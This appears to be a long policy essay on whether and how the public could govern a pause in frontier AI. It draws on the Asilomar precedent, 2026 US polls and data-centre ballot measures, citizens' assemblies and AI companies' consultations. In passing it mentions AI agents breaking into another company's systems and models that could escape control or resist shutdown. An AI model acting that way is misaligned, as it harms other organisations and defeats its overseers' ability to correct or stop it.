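Most of these scientists also depended on funding from the NIH, which the signatories had just asked to consider writing rules, so a researcher who ignored the letter risked annoying their funder. Academic biologists gain little from an experiment they can't publish, and publishing one that broke the pause would have exposed them, so the pause was partly verifiable without inspectors.

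The pause was also short and narrow. Scientists expected a conference within months and could continue other recombinant DNA work in the meantime. They had a reason to show restraint, because they feared government regulation if they did not regulate themselves.

The claim that scientists universally observed the moratorium can only apply to open science. In the same years, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that used genetic engineering, and the letter in *Science* calling for the moratorium had no influence over it.

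### What the critics said

Roy Curtiss, a biologist who attended Asilomar, told Greenfieldboyce (2025) that the scientists "were essentially evaluating their own work and its impact on society". The scientists who organised the meeting also excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda, although one working group still recommended a treaty against military uses.

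The historian Susan Wright thinks the omissions were deliberate. In Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, she argues that the conference was meant to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls, so the organisers had to avoid questions about military, industrial and medical uses. A kinder explanation is that biologists knew how to contain bacteria and had no special expertise in arms control. The organisers doubted until the end that participants would agree even on containment. But these reasons only justify leaving the larger questions to someone else, and the Cambridge board, which considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit, did not take them up either.

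Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on their technique in 1974, the year they signed Berg's letter, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) recounts that one of Asilomar's organisers found out and told nobody, fearing people would think the scientists wanted any set of rules that would let them resume work and profit from the patent. His silence may have saved the conference, but it meant that participants voted without knowing about the conflict of interest.

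Science for the People had told the participants in an open letter that the public must take part in such decisions. Fifty years later, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* makes a similar criticism, arguing that self-government may protect scientists' freedom for a while but eventually breeds distrust. Asked in 1977 whether he would raise the alarm again, Berg said he didn't know, according to Distillations.

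### The case for applying the precedent to AI

Fountain's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) presents Asilomar as a solution to a problem AI developers now face, which is that nobody wants to slow down alone. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) finds the better model in Cambridge, where residents allowed the research under restrictions. It credits the city's clear rules with attracting the biotechnology industry.

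Biogen, the first biotechnology company to settle in Cambridge, preferred the city's strict but predictable rules to the uncertainty of neighbouring towns. According to Scheffler, one of its executives wrote that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". But Biogen also wanted to be close to MIT and Harvard, so the rules were at most part of the attraction.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that risky research can continue safely under controls, citing decades of work without a documented public health incident. That record is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Grace notes, the feared hazards turned out to be close to non-existent, so the precautions were never tested. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed. If a single escape could have caused a catastrophe, precautions that halved the number of escapes would only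 have delayed it.

Grace saw two large differences between the recombinant DNA case and AI in 2015. Few top AI researchers were then leading work on AI's risks, and most of that work concerned dangers at least fifteen years away, whereas Berg's committee worried about experiments that were already planned. Both differences have since shrunk. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now campaign for a prohibition on superintelligence, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems.

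### Where the comparison breaks down

A pause in AI development differs from the recombinant DNA moratorium mainly in who can stop the work. The number of actors is a smaller obstacle, since fewer companies train frontier models than there were laboratories able to splice DNA. Berg and his colleagues ran their own laboratories and could halt their own experiments. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who signed the 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier", said survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Gao can refuse to work on a training run, but the company can give the job to someone else. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) observes that the warnings used to come from scientists and now come from technology magnates. The magnates have the power to stop the work, but they have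 far more to lose by stopping than Berg and his colleagues did.

Harvard's disputed laboratory was to cost $600,000 (about $3.5 million in today's money), according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Guideline Dilemma* (1978). The venture capital linked to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 is tens of thousands of times as much. AI also has no equivalent of the NIH, a public funder that most researchers need and that can attach safety conditions to its money. Even in biology, the NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal grants.

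A biologist could splice genes at a laboratory bench, so checking compliance with restrictions depended on publications, paperwork and colleagues. A frontier AI training run, by contrast, needs a data centre that anyone can see, but an onlooker can't tell which model the chips are training, and a company can profit from a model without publishing how it made it.

Cambridge could act because an escaped organism would probably have reached the laboratory's neighbours first, which made the research a matter of public health. Massachusetts's highest court later confirmed, in a case about toxic chemicals, that towns could set stricter health rules than the federal government. Residents can vote locally to keep out a data centre, but an AI model run elsewhere can still harm them. Developers can also move their work, as some biologists did. Walter Gilbert of Harvard did important cloning experiments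 at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, to avoid delays under the city's rules.

Foreign competition is a harder problem for an AI pause than it was for the recombinant DNA moratorium. Scientists from many countries came to Asilomar, and funding bodies abroad adopted similar recommendations. The US and Chinese governments regard AI as a source of national power, and each has reason to fear that the other would use a pause to catch up or pull ahead.

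A more recent moratorium in biology suggests how much these differences matter. In December 2024, scientists urged that nobody create mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life, because immune systems might not recognise them. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the call, had been working towards a mirror cell. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the moratorium's success to five conditions: scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had arrived, the field was small, no state had staked its position on winning, and the pioneers were willing to stop. It suggests that some scientists might have carried on if any of these conditions had been missing.

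Frontier AI clearly fails the conditions on money and state rivalry, but recombinant DNA did not meet all five conditions in 1974 either. The inventors were seeking a patent, the scientists disagreed about the danger, and the Soviet military was interested. The pause held anyway, probably because it covered only two types of experiment and lasted only a few months. That makes it a better precedent for a short pause in a specified kind of training than for an indefinite prohibition on superintelligence, which would require developers to give up the product their investors are paying for.

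## Opinion polls, local votes on data centres and the US elections of autumn 2026

Pollsters ask thousands of people about AI and record their first answers, whereas the residents on Cambridge's review board studied recombinant DNA for four months before giving the council an opinion. Few poll respondents have had reason to think about a training run, so the wording of a question can change the result a good deal. Unlike polls, votes can bind officials. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on dozens of local limits on data centres and gave Democrats control of Congress. Supporters of an AI pause can cite both the polls and the votes, although the local measures concerned buildings and not the training of models.

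### What the polls found

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The margin of sampling error was 2.9 percentage points. Seventy-six per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

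CBS News and its pollster YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development, but very few wanted to stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet respondents also saw a need to compete with China.

From 9 to 13 October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults about AI's effects. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 33 per cent saw a high risk that its growth would lead to human extinction. Two-thirds of respondents, and 54 per cent of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

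Organisations with a stake in the argument have run polls too. In September the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Common Dreams, also a progressive outlet, reported in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and found that 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

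The research company Public First polled people in Britain, Germany, France, Spain and Canada for Politico on 13–15 September, with an American sample for comparison. It questioned more than 2,000 people in each country. Between 45 and 51 per cent, depending on the country, thought AI was already advanced enough and that further development should pause. Between 31 and 40 per cent wanted work on more powerful models to continue, according to a Ukrainian account of the poll, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

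### How the wording changes the answer

| Pollster and date | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach that manages risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
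| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| Public First, September 2026, six countries | A pause because AI is advanced enough, or more powerful models because they would greatly benefit humanity | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
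| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

About two-thirds of Americans say AI is moving too fast, and the figure is steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 per cent in February. Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16 per cent chose. With that option available, only 19 per cent chose "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", which suggests that some of the AP-NORC respondents who were content with the pace had no firm view. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in early May, and 71 per cent answered "too fast".

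The party gap is less steady. YouGov's next poll, around the start of June, found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. AP-NORC had found a gap of 22 points in September. Republicans may have moved towards President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, or the two pollsters may have sampled different kinds of Republicans.

Poll questions that sound almost the same can measure different things. In a March survey by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51 per cent of respondents said AI was advancing faster than they had expected. This does not necessarily mean they thought it was advancing too fast, since someone who hopes AI will lead to new medicines could welcome the pace.

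"Too fast" is also a weak test of support for a pause, because the heads of several AI companies say that development should slow down, and a person who agrees with them may be content to let the companies set their own pace. The Fox News question is an even weaker test. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters favoured a "careful" approach, but almost everyone would agree with that, whether or not they wanted any training run to stop.

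Support was much lower when Public First named a pause and set it against the benefits of more powerful models. Data for Progress found 68 per cent support for the Sanders–Casar bill, which contains both a pause and a permanent ban, but it asked about the bill without a rival statement about what AI might do for humanity. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when they hear no case against it. The bill's pause would also end once a regulator was created, which may reassure people who would reject an open-ended stop.

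Respondents also had to give a single answer for both parts of the bill. A voter who wanted superintelligence banned but saw no need for a pause had to accept or reject both, so the 68 per cent doesn't measure support for either part alone. Common Dreams describes the banned programs as able to surpass human cognition and to resist attempts to shut them down, and few people would defend the second trait, whatever they think of the first.

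Bryson Gillette used a broader definition, AI smarter than humans "at nearly everything", and asked about companies building it. People who oppose that might want a government to build it instead, or want nobody to build it. But with 58 per cent opposed, at most 42 per cent can be in favour, well short of the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. The polls are better evidence that the public has not consented to superintelligence than that it has chosen a particular way to prevent it.

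### Priority, knowledge and cost

About eight in ten respondents told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most gave the same rating to economic growth, and about half gave it to promoting innovation. Respondents could rate every goal this highly, so the ratings don't show which one voters would give up when the goals conflict and a legislator has to choose between them.

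When voters rank their concerns, AI comes below several other issues. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but voters were more concerned about the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

People who say AI is moving too fast may also be thinking of something other than frontier models. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, almost twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing his job and could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. A pause in training larger language models might not stop self-driving trucks from being developed.

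Respondents agree even less about who should act. In the Fox poll, 28 per cent wanted to leave regulation to the technology industry, 26 per cent to the states, 24 per cent to Congress and 11 per cent to the president. In the ABC poll, 49 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI. A government that imposed a pause would be asking these people to trust it with a large new power.

Opinion on the drawbacks of a pause is harder to poll, because some of them would fall on the respondents. Half of ABC's respondents said AI was good for them personally, including some who must also have called it bad for society. Telling a pollster that AI should slow down is easier than accepting a later cure or a smaller pension fund. People are similarly divided over rivalry with China. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, 44 per cent told Public First they wanted a pause and 40 per cent wanted development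 to continue. Nearly half of these Trump voters also said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping the lead meant taking risks.

Even so, the majorities have some value. Most people have no detailed view on aviation safety either, and they can still reasonably want it regulated. About two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, and that share has barely changed. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports 68 per cent in a June and July survey of 1,320 adult citizens, unchanged from the spring. The share was about the same in ABC's October poll.

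### The local votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. These figures come from National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after all 41 counts were complete, and they match a tally by CNBC and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American elections. Ohio had 21 of the measures.

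Other counts differ mainly because they were made at different times. Late on election night, the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot listed 33 restrictive measures as passed or leading, with about a dozen still to be counted. *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (The New Republic, 2026) gave the total as "at least 33" of 41. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reported that about 33 of roughly 45 measures passed, and the 45 may come from adding the uncounted dozen to the 33. Ballotpedia counted measures across all of 2026 and found at least 50, of which 47 had been decided, 46 of them in favour of limits, according to *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026).

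Not all forty results in favour of limits were bans. The New Republic's headline says that all ten states voted to ban data centres, but its article counts at least six localities that did. Some measures only advised officials to act. Voters in one community kept an existing restriction by refusing to open publicly owned land to data centres. Ohio did not adopt a statewide ban, as a statewide proposal failed to qualify for the ballot. The industry's one success was also modest, since voters in Harwood, North Dakota, only declined to require an extra review for certain industrial projects.

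The measures that passed took several forms:

- **Limits on power:** the most common type, particularly in the Midwest, capped a data centre's demand for electricity, typically at 25 megawatts.
- **Temporary moratoriums:** one in Maine lasts 180 days, to give officials time to write rules.
- **Limits on water:** a Kansas measure bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons a day for ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it.
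- **Voter approval:** some communities now require a vote before a developer can build.

An advisory vote is a form of public input, which is at the bottom of the Democracy Levels scale described earlier. A requirement for voter approval is close to L4, because an application to build automatically triggers a binding vote. Residents of places with this requirement have more formal control over a data centre than any American has over the model inside it.

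Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens' petitions, rather than elected officials, put more than half the measures on the ballot, and that 77 per cent of voters across the measures opposed data centre development. It also reports that companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, though that estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, a group on the winning side.

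Voters' complaints were mostly about living near data centres. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by academics who surveyed 1,000 adults in August, found that 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, including noise, and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Thirteen per cent said they distrusted AI or its industry. In another poll, reported in Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular poll shows*, half of opponents cited the strain on water, energy and the environment.

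However, in a June poll published in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8 per cent of the people who opposed data centres knew of one near their home. Fear of future bills could explain some of the opposition among the rest, but so could dislike of AI. In exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI does more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.

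Annenberg's surveys suggest that opinions about local data centres and about AI can still move separately. Opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points in four months, to 61 per cent, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39 per cent. If people were opposing data centres mainly as a way to object to AI, both figures should have risen. Landes therefore has good reason to warn against treating a local decision about permits and costs as a vote to prohibit superintelligence.

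### Whether blocking a site slows training

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, plans to train its next model in an Ohio township that has just capped data centres at 25 megawatts. It could apply to another township, rent space in an existing data centre, or use more of its current chips for training and serve fewer customers for a while. The cap would mainly affect Larkfield's costs and timetable.

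Analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. National Law Review, which advises the industry's lawyers and investors, says that demand for data centres remains strong and that state law often protects projects that already have their permits. Moving abroad may become harder, because Trump threatened after the election to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas. That threat would push construction back to the United States without reducing the number of data centres.

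If enough places refuse data centres, developers will no longer find it easy to move projects elsewhere. National Law Review notes that data centres with permits and power are already becoming more valuable, and their owners may be able to charge higher rents. Frontier developers would then pay more for each training run and might have to wait for capacity. But they can afford to outbid almost anyone, so the shortage could hurt universities and small companies first.

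Even a severe shortage would be a crude way to make AI safer. A 25-megawatt cap would block a large data centre for streaming films but allow a smaller one running a dangerous experiment. The cap also would not restrict chips already installed, which can train a more capable model whenever the developer improves its methods.

### The Texas governor's pause

States have more power over data centres than townships do, and Texas matters more than most states because it accounts for roughly a quarter of the US data centre capacity due to open by 2030, according to a GLJ Research estimate cited by Free Press Journal. In 2025 the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in August 2026 he paused approvals for new data centres to connect to the grid.

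*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes the measure as a stop to new state permits. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that Texas was still issuing some after Abbott's announcement, and publicity was enough to make the state shut down the automatic system responsible. An outside group could verify this promise by comparing the permits with the governor's words, but an AI company's pause in training leaves no such public record.

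Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said he had paused permits "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction. She beat him in November. A state moratorium would be much harder to avoid than a township's cap, but it would apply only to new data centres, so tenants of Texas's existing ones could still train whatever models they liked.

### What mandate the elections gave

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Candidates who had campaigned partly on a data centre moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after attacking his opponent's support for data centre tax breaks. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

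The evidence most often cited for that view is an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says this 56 per cent referred to AI and data centres, but Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres. In either version, the poll would not distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about extinction, or from investors who wanted more data centres built.

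Voters can also call something a major factor without it deciding their vote. Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' top concerns. CBS found that most self-identified Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area and voted for Republican candidates anyway.

The August survey offers a more careful case that the issue helped Democrats. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 per cent to 25. They were already more likely to be Democrats, but the link remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. The issue may have won Democrats votes, but people may also have turned against data centres because they disliked Trump, who promoted them. A single survey of voting intentions can't separate the two explanations.

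The results give local officials a clear mandate to restrict data centres. They also give Congress good grounds to regulate AI, since two-thirds of Americans think the government does too little, a view common in both parties. Support for a pause in frontier training is less certain. It ranges from about half to two-thirds depending on the question, and nobody has yet had to vote for a pause knowing what they would have to give up. A pause would also need to pass a Congress in which Democrats disagree about how far to go, and then overcome opposition from a president who is against slowing down.

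Some of the new members do want to stop AI development. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, called for a pause on AI development during his campaign. But he built the campaign around opposing local data centres, so even in his district it is hard to say how many people voted for him because of the pause.

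## Citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and consultations run by AI companies

Few of the voters who elected William Lawrence to Congress are likely to have studied frontier AI before they voted. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give randomly chosen people evidence and time to discuss it before asking for their judgement. Members of an assembly write recommendations together. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask each person the same questions before and after the discussion and measure how the answers change. Universities and AI companies have used these methods, and some looser ones, to consult people about AI, but they do not appear to have asked participants whether developers should pause frontier training.

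### How the two methods work

Over two weekends in November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland deliberated about AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The national statistical office drew 7,000 addresses at random. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a survey about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days.
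2. The organisers drew 40 members from the volunteers by lot. They weighted the draw so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.
3. On the first day a professor from the centre explained how AI works, and two members of parliament discussed regulation and security.
4. On the second day members questioned experts, then worked in small groups to identify the most important problems.
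5. On the third day they narrowed eight clusters of problems to five, and each small group set objectives for one of them.
6. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them and voted on which to keep.

Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, finds from three American cases that people are ready to take part in well-designed deliberation. In Switzerland, only about 2.5 per cent of the people invited volunteered. The volunteers were more likely than survey respondents as a whole to have a university education (49 per cent against 44) and less likely to place themselves on the right (7 per cent against 11). The weighted draw reduced the share of graduates to 37.5 per cent, but it could not correct for unmeasured traits, such as how much someone enjoys debating technology. Open calls for comments can attract an even narrower group. Aaronson and Moreno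 found that academics sent 57.5 per cent of the responses to Colombia's consultation on AI, and only one came from someone writing as a private individual.

A deliberative poll has similar stages but ends with a survey. A random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the survey again, according to California 100, an initiative that released the results of one such poll with Stanford and Berkeley. In that poll, support for one-stop shops for business permits rose from 62 to 76 per cent.

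News events could also cause a rise like that, so some polls add a control group whose members answer both surveys without deliberating. If a control group had moved from 62 to 66 per cent, deliberation would account for about 10 of the 14 points. According to Participedia, America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters, selected its participants and its control group by the same sampling method.

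Stanford ran a deliberative poll on AI regulation in October 2025, again using control groups. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, including its effects on work, healthcare and housing. The law is not aimed at generative models such as ChatGPT, so the poll provides little evidence of whether participants would want the next one trained. The lab's summary does not report how opinions changed. With 52 people in the Colorado group, any single percentage has a margin of sampling error of about 14 points, although comparing the same people's answers before and after deliberation is more precise.

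Members of the Swiss assembly viewed AI more favourably by the end, and the average change was statistically significant. However, the assembly had no control group, and a professor from the AI research centre that hosted it gave the opening lecture. One of its proposals is for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel steered, but they could not easily have noticed if the briefings had left something out.

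*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to well-reasoned arguments. This is some reassurance about why opinions move, but the link is a correlation, and members can't be persuaded by a good argument for or against a pause if nobody makes it.

### What the Swiss assembly asked for

The assembly made 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, education and access, work, the labelling of human and AI creations, and responsible use. Its members had become more positive about AI but still asked for regulation, including a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

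None of the five headings concerned whether developers should train more capable models. Members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", but concluded that politicians should act faster. They also wanted limits on AI systems' power to make decisions autonomously. In the survey beforehand, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, but this worry did not become one of the assembly's five priorities. Cybercrime, which worried 81 per cent, does appear among its objectives.

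A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, similarly predicted that AI safety would not come up in most assemblies unless somebody raised it. The post also warned that an early verdict could persist, and imagined a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that ranked air pollution first and left climate change for later. The Swiss result partly supports the prediction about AI safety. An organiser who wants citizens' judgement on a pause will probably have to ask for it directly.

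### The companies' own consultations

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each paid for public consultation on AI. Each company chose the question, which presupposed that the company would build the model.

| Exercise | Question | Who took part | Effect on the product | Say over training or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | What rules should a chatbot follow? | About 1,000 Americans, recruited online | One principle in Claude 3's constitution | None |
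| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | How could the public help to set rules for AI? | Ten research teams, with participants they recruited | No direct change known | None |
| Meta, Community Forum on chatbots, 2023 | How should AI chatbots develop and interact with people? | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Unclear | None |

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had participants suggest rules and vote online on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles that guides part of a model's training, and trained an experimental model on it. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that one principle in Claude's constitution, on respect for disability rights, came from this research.

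The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, objects that the constitution informs only parts of reinforcement learning, so participants had to accept every other choice about the model. It also thinks the organisers explained too little, citing the rule "AI should be more convenient". That criticism seems fair, since the Swiss assembly spent much of its first weekend on briefings, and a rule like this one gives an engineer almost no guidance.

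OpenAI's grants funded research into methods, including *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023). The project used GPT-4 to turn points of agreement among members of the public into draft policy clauses, which experts and the public then revised before a final vote. The team used this process to write policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars, and between 75 and 81 per cent of participants supported the resulting policies. One round cost about $10,000 and took two weeks, which weakens the objection that public input must be slow.

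The Odyssean Institute points out that OpenAI's grantees could only advise, and it compares the programme to market research. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in response to a separate survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Neither exercise affected OpenAI's decisions about what to train or when to release it.

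Meta used Stanford's deliberative polls. Participants in its chatbot forum questioned panels of competing experts, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Stanford CDDRL's *AI Wearables* reports that a later forum asked 550 people in the United States and India about wearable AI devices. In November 2025, 503 people in the same two countries discussed AI agents in an industry-wide forum, according to Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies. Of the three subjects, agents came closest to frontier development, but participants discussed how companies should develop and deploy them and were not offered the option of stopping.

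All of these exercises are at L1, the advisory level of the Democracy Levels scale. Advisory input may be enough for deciding how a chatbot should behave, but it is poorly suited to deciding whether to train a model that could escape its developer's control.

### What governments did with the answers

Neither the Swiss assembly nor Stanford's national poll obliged a government to reply, and there is no sign so far that any government has formally replied. EPFL describes the Swiss proposals as a working basis for political and academic reflection. Colorado postponed enforcement of its AI law until 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology, but the legislature voted for the delay in August 2025, before Stanford's participants met.

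Assemblies on other subjects show that their influence depends heavily on arrangements made beforehand. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament later weakened others. When Ireland's parliament set up its assembly in 2016, it required the government to respond to every recommendation. The assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, the government called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change.

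Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, suggests that organisers use AI to compare recommendations with later laws and publish the results. This would make it easier to see when a government has ignored the recommendations, but it would not give citizens a way to make the government act on them.

### Acceptable risk and technical thresholds

People who favour assemblies disagree about how much to ask of them. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), the blogger Xiyue proposes that assemblies decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept. They could also set limits on officials' emergency powers in advance and later judge whether officials had kept to those limits. But Xiyue would leave diagnosing technical incidents to specialists, because the work is urgent, needs rare expertise and may involve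 information too dangerous to share.

This division works well in an emergency, because an assembly that meets on alternate weekends can't decide in time what to do about agents that are attacking another company's servers. Once a pause has begun, urgency is a much weaker reason for the division, and the Cambridge review board showed that lay people with enough time can write a detailed technical condition.

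Values and technical thresholds are also hard to separate. A limit such as "no more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of escape" is a judgement about acceptable risk, but someone must then choose a test to show that a model meets it. If experts choose an easy test, they loosen the limit without telling anyone. Members therefore need to understand the test well enough to object to it, even if they could not have designed it.

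*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that citizens choose between technical documents rather than write them. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing. It would pick three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by developers, researchers and members of the public whose petitions had drawn 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would evaluate how models trained on each one performed. Developers could ignore the council's choice, but they would lose access to federal contracts that required it. The contracts would give the council influence over how models behave but not over whether a developer trains a more powerful one, although a government could in principle refuse to buy from a company that broke a pause.

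In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026) go further and call for a global citizens' assembly on the pace of development itself. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together and each is tempted to leave for a hare because the others might. All the hunters prefer the stag, so they need only confidence that the others will stay. Evaluators could provide some of that confidence by reporting what developers do, but a rival government has little reason to believe their reports if developers hire them and write the risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want the assembly to be independent of both developers and governments, so that it can serve as a witness every side finds credible.

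Their argument depends on every developer and government preferring a shared slowdown to winning alone. One that would rather win has a reason to race even if it trusts all the others, and an assembly's credibility would not change that. In an earlier essay, Landemore herself doubted that enough time was left for a global assembly to meet in person. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a global assembly was being set up, but with climate as its first subject. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes assemblies, considers some slowness an advantage because it may delay decisions just long enough to take safety into account.

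### AI agents as stand-ins for the public

Some researchers hope to save people time by having AI agents deliberate for them. A team from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago built agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). Agents could attend far more discussions than anyone has time for. They might also help with decisions that depend on information companies and governments can't readily share, which often includes a developer's evidence about an unreleased model.

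The team asked 746 people to divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an AI agent in their place, or gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent still closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. Even in the direct discussion, each participant talked only to AI agents playing other members of the public, so the experiment can't show how well agents would replace discussion among people.

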